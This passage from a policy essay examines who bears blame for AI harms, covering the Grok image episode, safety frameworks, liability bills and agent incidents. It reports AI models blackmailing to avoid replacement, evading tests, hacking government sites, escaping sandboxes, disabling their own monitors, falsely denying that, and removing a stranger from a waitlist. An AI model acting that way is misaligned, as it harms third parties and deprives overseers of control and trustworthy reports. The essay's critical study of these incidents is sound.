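That is correct, and the people who requested the images deserve blame for them. But 3 million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute, far too many for X to handle by investigating users one at a time. xAI could change what Grok would draw for everyone at once. On January 9 it restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, a step Britain's government called insulting to victims because it turned an unlawful capability into a premium service. Within a week, X said it had stopped all users from using Grok's account to edit pictures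 of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot afterwards could still get sexualized images of people they had described as unwilling.

Regulators focused on the decision to release the feature. On January 12, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before significantly changing its service. Two weeks later, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok in the European Union. California's attorney general also opened an investigation of xAI. None of them had to decide whether users or xAI were more to blame. Britain also targeted users by bringing into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent, and it proposed banning tools designed to make such images.

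The Grok episode is a clearer example of the framing than the Raine filing, because Musk was not answering a complaint in court and could have addressed the product first. The framing also failed quickly, because anyone could repeat the request and see what Grok did, whereas outsiders can seldom test a claim about a private conversation.

### When developers describe their own failures

OpenAI has also publicly acknowledged faults in its own system. In August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Three months later, its lawyers wrote about Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Both accounts can be accurate, but parents would draw different conclusions about what needs fixing depending on which one they read.

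Developers have also tested their own models for misbehavior and published the results. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure doesn't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. But nobody in the scenario asked for blackmail, and a company that wanted to place all blame on users would have little reason to publish the result.

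Developers report similar findings in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research tested whether models would secretly break rules or hide what they had done. Special training reduced such behavior in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, though the researchers warned that the model may have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests.

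OpenAI has also disclosed failures outside experiments like these. By mid-October 2026, Fortune reported, it had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps with little human approval. These cases are probably the best single piece of evidence that AI companies don't talk only about misuse by users.

AI developers take a legal risk when they publish their own systems' failures. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states cite OpenAI's own admissions about its agents, and Iowa's suit has a separate count about how the company tests them. If disclosures regularly end up in complaints, lawyers will advise companies to publish less. Carmakers faced a similar problem once courts accepted that they had to design for crashes, because a memo about a dangerous part could then be used against them.

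Developers' public statements therefore show no uniform pattern. A proper test would take a list of harmful incidents compiled by outsiders and compare the developer's first explanation of each with what investigators later found. Without such a list, both critics, who can cite Grok, and defenders, who can cite the 19 cases, will seem to be right.

Terms of use nearly always emphasize the user's conduct because they are contracts that list what customers may not do, so counting their prohibitions would prove little about whether developers emphasize misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic publish separate documents on how their models should behave, but a user who is harmed when a model departs from those documents doesn't necessarily have a claim for breach of contract.

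### What the safety frameworks cover

Several developers publish safety frameworks, in which they list the severe dangers they will test their models for and say what they will do if a model becomes capable enough to pose them. For example, a company may promise to add safeguards before releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The table counts the dangers in five frameworks. Each danger counts once, even if the company sets several levels for it. Chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction count together as one danger, and cyberattacks as another. A danger belongs under "malicious people" if the harm would come mainly from someone who wants to cause it, and under "the system itself" if the system could cause the harm by acting against its developer's and user's wishes. AI that speeds up AI research has its own column because it could make both kinds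 of harm worse.

| Framework | Malicious people | The system itself | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Ten of the 17 dangers come from malicious people. Every framework includes weapons, and all but Anthropic's have a separate category for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale. Under "the system itself", Anthropic considers whether a model could carry out sabotage, and Google DeepMind considers whether it could use reasoning to get around human control. Meta and xAI use the term "loss of control".

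The result depends on the counting rule. OpenAI has a second list of five "research categories", which it studies but which don't trigger the same commitments. Four of them concern the system's own behavior, such as hiding its abilities during tests or undermining safeguards. The fifth, nuclear and radiological weapons, doesn't change the count because all weapons of mass destruction already count as one danger in the table. With the other four included, malicious people account for 10 of 21 dangers, slightly less than half. The count also omits the safeguards against a misaligned model, which OpenAI's framework describes alongside those against malicious users.

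A count also treats strict and loose commitments as equal. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. Its main criterion for loss of control was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Google DeepMind described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Overall, the frameworks are more specific about misuse than about failures of the systems themselves.

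Companies often revise these documents, and not all in the same direction. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had a full category for models acting autonomously, but the 2025 version moved it to the research list. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the company added loss of control in 2026.

None of the five frameworks has a category for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to kill himself. The frameworks cover catastrophes, so this isn't surprising, but it leaves a harm alleged in dozens of lawsuits outside the documents that companies present as their main safety commitments. The harm also doesn't fit well under either misuse or system failure. Adam Raine wasn't trying to hurt anyone else, and a model that has learned to please its users may be doing roughly what its training rewarded.

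### Innocent reasons to stress misuse

A company can have good reasons to talk about malicious users. Such users already exist, and the company can often detect them because it holds their account records. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on the scammers, hackers and propagandists they have banned. The threat is also growing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September.

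Misuse is also easier to test for. A company can ask a virologist to check whether a model's instructions would work. Testing whether a model would deceive its developer is harder, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only during the test. This could explain why the commitments on weapons are more precise, even if developers have no wish to shift blame.

Visibility can't fully explain the emphasis on misuse. AI failure, not misuse, was the most prominent mechanism in the incidents Hoffmann studied. Many of those incidents involved systems that these five companies didn't make, but they suggest that failures are at least as visible to outsiders as misuse is. The frameworks also give a lot of space to biological weapons because of how many people they could kill, not because terrorists are already making them with chatbots.

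### The opposite complaint

Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating how dangerous their own systems are. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that talk of all-powerful AI serves as advertising and draws attention away from harms such as surveillance and bad automated decisions. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller rivals, an accusation Anthropic denied.

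AI companies publicly warn that their systems might deceive or overpower people, which counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that they hide their systems' faults. But a company could issue such warnings and still hide the faults of models it has already released. A warning about what a future model might do admits no liability and may even impress investors, while an admission that last year's model contributed to a particular boy's death could cost the company a great deal of money.

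A developer's statements about harm that has already happened matter more than how often it mentions misalignment. The 19 published agent cases therefore carry more weight than the blackmail experiment, and the Raine filing more than the safety frameworks.

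## Which parallels hold when people misuse AI systems?

When someone deliberately hurts other people with an AI system, the closest parallel is with guns. In both cases, a criminal comes between the company and the victim, and American politicians have proposed protecting AI developers much as Congress protected gun makers in 2005. But a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can see how people use it and change it at any time, which a gun maker can't do once a pistol has left the factory.

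### The White House proposal and the gun law

In March 2026, the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress pass a national AI law that would stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The 2005 gun law, in the U.S. Code, bars lawsuits over the "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun "by the person or a third party". In both cases, the company's protection depends on someone else breaking the law. The stated reasons are also similar. Congress called the lawsuits against gun makers an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce, and the White House calls AI development "inherently interstate".

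The two texts differ in ways that would matter to a victim.

- The gun law also covers people hurt by their own unlawful misuse. The AI proposal covers only what third parties do, so it probably wouldn't affect the Raine family's lawsuit, but it could affect the one over the shooting at Florida State University.
- The gun law covers damages as well as fines and penalties. In the AI proposal, "penalize" could mean only fines, or it could include money that a court awards to a victim. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, treats it as a general rule against holding developers liable for what third parties do.
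- The gun law has exceptions, including one for some defective designs. The AI proposal has none, but the White House separately wants states to keep enforcing general laws against AI developers, such as those on fraud and consumer protection.

A victim could argue that product liability is one of those general laws, because it applies to every industry. The developer would reply that the state was punishing it for someone else's crime. The White House does not explain which recommendation should take precedence.

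Tran expects this uncertainty to influence which rules states try to pass. California's SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for users in crisis. A company without one has broken the law whatever its users did. But if a state required developers to keep monitoring use and to adapt their safeguards as people found new ways around them, a developer could more easily claim that the state was penalizing it for what its users did, so states might stick to narrow rules.

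The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, preferring to rely on existing agencies. Gun makers likewise received protection from lawsuits, with no safety regulator to take the courts' place.

### What SB 3444 would have done

Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) would have protected developers of "frontier models" from liability for "critical harms". It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost of over $100 million, and critical harms as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways, only the first of which clearly involves misuse. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself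 did something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to meet these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a report on its safety tests when it released the model.

A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements, or by letting a federal agency test its models.

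SB 3444 would have given AI developers the most protection in the worst disasters. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to check whether its model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, its protocol never promised that check, and a terrorist uses the model to kill 300 people. The developer was negligent but not reckless, because it did not knowingly ignore a serious risk, and the bill would have protected it. If the terrorist had killed or seriously injured only 99 people and caused little property damage, ordinary law would have applied and the victims could have sued for negligence.

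SB 3444 also required developers to follow their protocols only "prior to the release" of a model, so a developer that stopped watching for misuse the day after release might have kept its protection. The gun law doesn't require manufacturers to have a safety plan, so SB 3444 was stricter in that respect. But unlike the gun law, it had no exception for defective design.

OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). A spokesperson said its approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic preferred a bill then numbered SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident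 reports and, according to Munis, made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

OpenAI changed its position in May. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The company said some people had mistaken its silence on that part of the bill for support. This explanation is hard to accept, since the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". But the reversal had practical consequences, because OpenAI then joined Anthropic in backing SB 315, a newer version of SB 3261 that also required outside audits.

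The Illinois Senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). SB 315 became law on July 6 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it to government safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald.

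### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws with a federal one. By early December 2026 it had not done so for AI, and the White House's recommendation on third parties was still not binding.

President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing them anyway. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued Colorado over its AI law, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since the order, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law.

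Members of Congress have put forward several versions of a national law.

| 2026 | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| March | Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Set national AI rules and repeal Section 230 |
| June | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Preempt state AI laws for three years |
| July | FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and others | Set uniform rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk |
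| September | Draft by Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws |

Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that Blackburn's draft departs from the White House's position on developers' liability. In June she was negotiating a package that would trade child safety and deepfake protections for some form of preemption, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the June House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would regulate the largest developers most strictly, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

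*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the September draft, which differs most from the gun law. The draft would take power from the states but give developers a federal duty to be careful. Congress gave gun makers no comparable duty in 2005.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Europe is moving in the opposite direction from the White House proposal, since its new Product Liability Directive also covers AI systems.

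American courts have not settled the question. The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a teenager's suicide. The judge let the case go ahead without deciding whether the chatbot's design was defective. She treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The judge also wrote that Character Technologies, which had claimed First Amendment protection, had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that writes a chatbot's text. If the app is a product, a jury can ask whether the company should have designed it differently, as juries do for steering columns and food slicers.

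*Garcia* concerned harm to a user. Product liability also protects bystanders in most states, so the same reasoning could help someone whom a user deliberately hurts. But that victim would still have to connect the crime to a design flaw.

Some Illinois legislators wanted to answer the question by statute. H.B. 5044 would have declared chatbots to be products and made their providers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of negligence, according to EPIC (2026), which supported the bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) dealt with misuse more directly. It would have made a business liable as if it were the developer when the business intentionally misused an AI system against its maker's express warranty and caused harm. That rule would put liability on a misuser that can pay damages, unlike most individual criminals.

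### What a developer can do when it hosts the model

Most people use the leading AI models through the developer's own service. The model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the user sends it requests over the internet. In that arrangement the developer can act at several points:

1. Software can check a request before the model answers it.
2. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests.
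3. Other software can check the answer before the user sees it.
4. Staff can review suspicious accounts, close them and sometimes contact the police.
5. The developer can change or withdraw the model for everybody at once.

Anthropic's experience in June 2026 shows how completely a developer can withdraw a hosted model. The federal government suspended the company's Mythos 5 model after its launch, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). Anthropic's Fable model was also unavailable that month. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the government lifted export controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards. To withdraw its pistols as completely, Glock would have to find millions of owners and persuade them to return their guns.

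A developer that hosts its model is more like a gun store than a gun manufacturer, because it deals with the user directly and may notice warning signs. If Congress copied the gun law for AI, including the exception for sellers who should have known that a customer was dangerous, a developer that kept serving such a customer could still be liable. The White House proposal doesn't contain this exception.

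A company that uses its control over an AI system to catch a poisoner also has to examine the conversations of people who ask about poisons because they write detective stories or have a toddler. A security engineer and a burglar may ask the same question about a lock. Misusers can also split a plan into harmless-looking questions and put them to different companies' systems. If developers were liable only for misuse they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for it. The "should have known" standard in the rule for gun sellers reduces that incentive.

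### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can't see what that person does with it, refuse a request or take the copy back, so an open-weight model is much more like a gun than a hosted model is.

Users who can download a model's weights can also train it further and remove much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is a bit like installing a switch that makes a Glock fire automatically. New Jersey alleges that Glock left its pistol too easy to convert, and someone could make the same complaint about a model whose safeguards can be removed in an afternoon. A developer can best prevent misuse before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or deciding not to publish the weights.

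Open weights are harder to control than guns in two ways. American gun stores must check a buyer's background, but nobody has to check who downloads a model. People can also copy a model without limit, while each pistol can arm only one person at a time.

Open models also have advantages. Researchers can examine them, hospitals can use them without sending records to another company, and small firms can build on them cheaply. Making publishers pay for every crime committed with their models would probably end most open releases, including those of models too weak to help a criminal much. Companies often run open models as a service for customers, and it makes sense to expect more from these companies, since they regain the control that the original developer gave up.

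### When worry about misuse changes the product

Carmakers talked about reckless drivers instead of changing the steering column, but AI developers who worry about misuse usually change the product. They add filters, hold back abilities they consider too dangerous, and train models to refuse harmful requests. The safety frameworks that list biological weapons and cyberattacks also describe safeguards against them.

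A company frames a danger as user misconduct when it cites misuse to argue that it owed nobody a safer design, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family. A company that warns about terrorists and then builds a better filter is not doing this, because it has accepted that it should prevent foreseeable misuse.

Remedies designed for misuse can still be too narrow. A filter that catches questions about nerve gas doesn't help a user who gets the wrong drug dose from the chatbot. It may also annoy thousands of chemistry students for every criminal it stops. These remedies do put money and attention into the product, but not necessarily into fixing the faults that hurt the most people.

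### The product's part in the crime

Unlike a gun, an AI system can help its user plan a crime. It can also write a scam message, adapt it to each victim and answer their replies. In a case over a school shooting, a victim's family alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on using his weapon and on when he could hurt the most people, according to Transformer.

Commenting on a Florida inquiry into an April 2025 shooting, OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage crime. This is a serious argument because, if the same facts were on the first page of a web search, a refusal might not have saved anyone. Zimring asked whether an attacker with a knife would have killed as often as one with a gun. The similar question for AI is whether a criminal achieves more with the system than he could have with a search engine, a library and patience.

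The answer will differ by crime. A chatbot adds little by repeating a fact that anyone can look up, but it can add a lot by combining scattered facts, correcting a beginner's mistakes or writing 10,000 personal messages in an evening.

The product's contribution also matters for Section 230, which treats one party as the writer of content and another as only its host. Tran points out that a user who starts a conversation with a chatbot doesn't write or control its reply, and that the developer and the model don't fit neatly into either role.

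### When one person can hurt thousands

Drunk driving laws could save many lives without stopping every drunk driver, because each driver kills few people. If one person can kill thousands by misusing an AI system, deterring most misuse may not be enough.

Suppose 20 people want to make a biological weapon with an AI model. Fear of prison stops nine in ten of them, and half of those who try succeed. Each of the 20 then has a 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% chance of succeeding. If their attempts are independent,

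chance that someone succeeds = 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%.

Suppose the developer also adds safeguards that cut the success rate of an attempt from 50% to 5%. Each person's chance of succeeding falls to 0.5%, and the chance that at least one person succeeds falls to about 10%. With only safeguards or only deterrence, that chance would be 64%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a society would want both safeguards and deterrence.

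The attempts may not be independent, because someone who finds a way around a safeguard can publish it for everyone to use. Deterrence also fails against people who expect to die in the attack. Ordinary scams are more like drunk driving, since stopping half the scammers would prevent roughly half the harm.

### The five questions applied

AI misuse does not match any one of the older industries on all five questions.

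| Industry | Who suffers the harm? | Could the maker foresee it? | Is a safer design cheap? | Who holds the data? | Have measures aimed at users worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Drivers, passengers and pedestrians | Yes, crashes happen daily | Often, as with door locks | The government, for fatal crashes | Belt and drunk driving laws did, slogans mostly didn't |
| Guns | Crime victims, and owners who kill themselves | In general, but rarely the particular crime | Sometimes, but personalized guns remain unproven | Police and health agencies, with gaps | Partly; safe-storage laws appear to protect children |
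| Gambling | Gamblers and their families | Yes, heavy play is normal use | Yes to build, but it reduces income | Mostly the companies | Slogans and optional limits mostly haven't |
| Software | Customers and people whose data they hold | Yes, attacks are routine | Safe defaults are, rewriting old code isn't | Vendors, customers and security firms | Training barely has |
| Social media | Users, especially teenagers | Yes, for known risks such as grooming | Often, but it may reduce use | The companies | Optional time limits barely have |
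| AI misuse | Often bystanders, possibly thousands | Mostly, since developers list the main dangers | Often for hosted models, rarely for open weights after release | Developers for hosted models, often nobody for open weights | Little evidence yet; banned users can open new accounts |

AI misuse most resembles gun misuse in that it can harm bystanders, who never agreed to the developer's terms of use. With hosted models, it most resembles social media misuse in that the company holds the data and can change the product.

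The evidence on whether bans reduce AI misuse is weak because developers rarely publish what happens after they ban someone. They report how many accounts they closed, but a ban could end a scam or move it to a competitor's system. To find out, companies would have to share information about offenders or let outside researchers follow the scams.

### Should the law limit developers' liability?

The best argument for limiting developers' liability starts with how useful these systems are. A model that explains chemistry helps students, nurses and factory inspectors, but its developer receives only a small part of that benefit. If the developer had to pay for all the harm that a few criminals do with those explanations, it would refuse too many good requests or stop covering whole subjects. Criminals would still have other sources, and large companies would survive the lawsuits more easily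 than small ones or volunteers.

Tran calls it a well-established principle that companies are not liable for what third parties do with legally sold products. A national rule would also spare developers from 50 different standards. For the largest disasters, liability might not work well, since no company could pay for a million deaths. It could make sense to require precautions in advance and give developers who take them some certainty in return.

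SB 3444 was a poor version of that exchange. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Munis, said its requirements were very weak given the nearly total protection it would have offered. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't affect its liability for highly dangerous activities, while SB 3444 would have made victims prove intention or recklessness. The bill would also have left victims without any other source of compensation. The Price-Anderson Act, which limits the liability of American nuclear plants, at least requires plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund.

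The broader reply is that courts can already separate fair claims from unfair ones. Tran thinks they can probably handle many AI cases with the existing rules on design defects and foreseeable misuse, but that design failures will get harder to tell from unexpected uses as conversations grow longer and more open-ended. In American negligence law, a third party's crime does not automatically excuse someone who should have taken care because of the danger of that crime. For example, a landlord who ignores broken locks after several burglaries can be liable for the next one.

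AI developers would find it hard to claim they could not foresee a terrorist asking about viruses, since their own safety frameworks discuss it. But a victim would still have to prove that a reasonable safeguard was missing and that it would have made a difference. Those requirements already protect a careful developer from paying for most crimes. A liability shield would mainly give that developer certainty and lower legal bills, while a careless developer would gain much more.

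## Who is to blame when an AI agent causes harm that nobody asked for?

The companies that build and deploy an AI agent usually bear most of the responsibility when it causes harm that nobody asked for, because they decide what it can do. The person who gave the agent its task may have done nothing wrong. With earlier automated systems, companies could usually point to a human who was supposed to be watching.

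### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its maker.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. But they had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and automation had left them with only the rarest and hardest part of the job.

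In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person doing monotonous work to catch its software's mistakes.

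### Tesla's drivers

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's steering and speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under a truck crossing the highway. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (Dent, 2018) contrasts the two federal investigations that followed. NHTSA found no safety defect and said the system had generally performed as designed, which implied that the driver was responsible for how he used it. The NTSB also blamed human error, including the truck driver's failure to yield. But it concluded that Tesla had contributed by letting Brown use Autopilot on a road it was not meant for and stop paying attention for long periods.

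NHTSA was investigating whether the car had a defect that justified a recall, while the NTSB was investigating why the crash had happened. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA eventually moved closer to the NTSB's view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it.

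In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame between a driver and Tesla. George McGee was driving through Key Largo on Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

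In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said that no car could have prevented the crash and that McGee had accepted responsibility from the start. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla's remaining option was to appeal to the Eleventh Circuit.

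McGee was more than a moral crumple zone, because he did look away and press the pedal. The jury could accept this and still hold Tesla liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings. A crash record that lists a single critical reason, like those in the survey behind the 94% figure, would probably have mentioned only McGee.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government documents. On June 19 the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company's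 review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later.

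Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and ordered an urgent review (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). He also sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. His government has since announced plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

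Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI did not try to blame a user, and in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) it apologized for what its models had done during internal training and evaluation and for how it had responded. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to learn more first, and that this had been a mistake. Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organizations' websites, though the company told the inquiry that it had found no Australian government sites among them.

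Kwon called what happened accidental and suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sound advice, because criminals use agents too. But as a response to the Medicare breach, it resembles the 1920s safety lessons that taught children to stay out of the street, because it puts the burden of adapting to the machine on the people at risk.

### Ordinary instructions

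On October 20, OpenAI described two cases in which AI agents had weakened the systems meant to catch them misbehaving. It had already published 19 other cases of agent misbehavior. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

In the first case, someone had told an agent not to send messages while it searched the company's workplace chat. Later, while repairing a testing system, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. In the second, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor to match an example it was copying. It then told the user it had not removed the monitor.

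OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their work. It also said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Over-persistence could explain the missing monitor, but it is harder to see how it explains the false denial.

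An Australian asked an AI assistant to get him into a full gym class. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, the assistant changed the booking system without permission, removed another customer from the waiting list and then could not undo the removal (ASD (2026)). The man had not approved taking another customer's place.

### Why blaming the user fails here

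Blaming harm on user misconduct assumes that somebody behaved badly, that warnings or penalties would stop most people from doing the same, and that the maker no longer controlled the product by then. These assumptions mostly hold when a man buys a pistol and robs a pharmacy, but they fit the agent incidents poorly.

The Medicare breach involved no wrongdoer whom a penalty could deter. Drunk driving laws work because a drinker can think about losing his license before he drives. Even if OpenAI's researchers had feared prison, they could still have asked the same harmless question about medical spending. An agent has no license to lose, but its developer can change the product by training it to behave differently.

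The instructions were also too ordinary for a warning to help. A company could tell its programmers to add "but leave the security alerts on" whenever they ask an agent not to send messages, but they would still have to foresee every other way an agent might misread their instructions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the same pattern across dozens of breaches, in which people set the objective and agents improvised the means. Telling users to choose better objectives would not change how agents improvise.

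The Medicare breach involved an agent that OpenAI was using internally, so there was no customer and no terms of use to break. Product liability law generally applies to products that a company has put on the market, so it would do little for someone hurt during a model's training. That person would probably have to prove negligence. Criminal law is also a poor fit, because hacking offenses usually require a person who intended the access. Safety frameworks may promise tests before a model's release, but those tests can come too late because the model may already be using the internet.

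Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Even developers can be slow to notice an incident. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained. OpenAI then invited three researchers from two nonprofits to examine the incident. But it set the terms of their review, which covered roughly one week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure (Fortune (2026)).

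Outsiders can collect some evidence. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) offered rewards for clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. Such a contest can show what agents are capable of doing, but not what happened on a developer's own computers last June. Incident-reporting laws could help if they cover harm from models still used only inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

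### When a model suspects a test

Crash tests helped settle arguments about cars because a steering column behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road. AI developers also test their models before release, but a model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested.

Some models do suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, sometimes said so to its testers. After OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to secretly break rules less often, its reasoning more often mentioned being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking.

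Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. The rate that a tester measures is

measured rate = (share of tests it suspects × 1%) + (share it doesn't × 10%).

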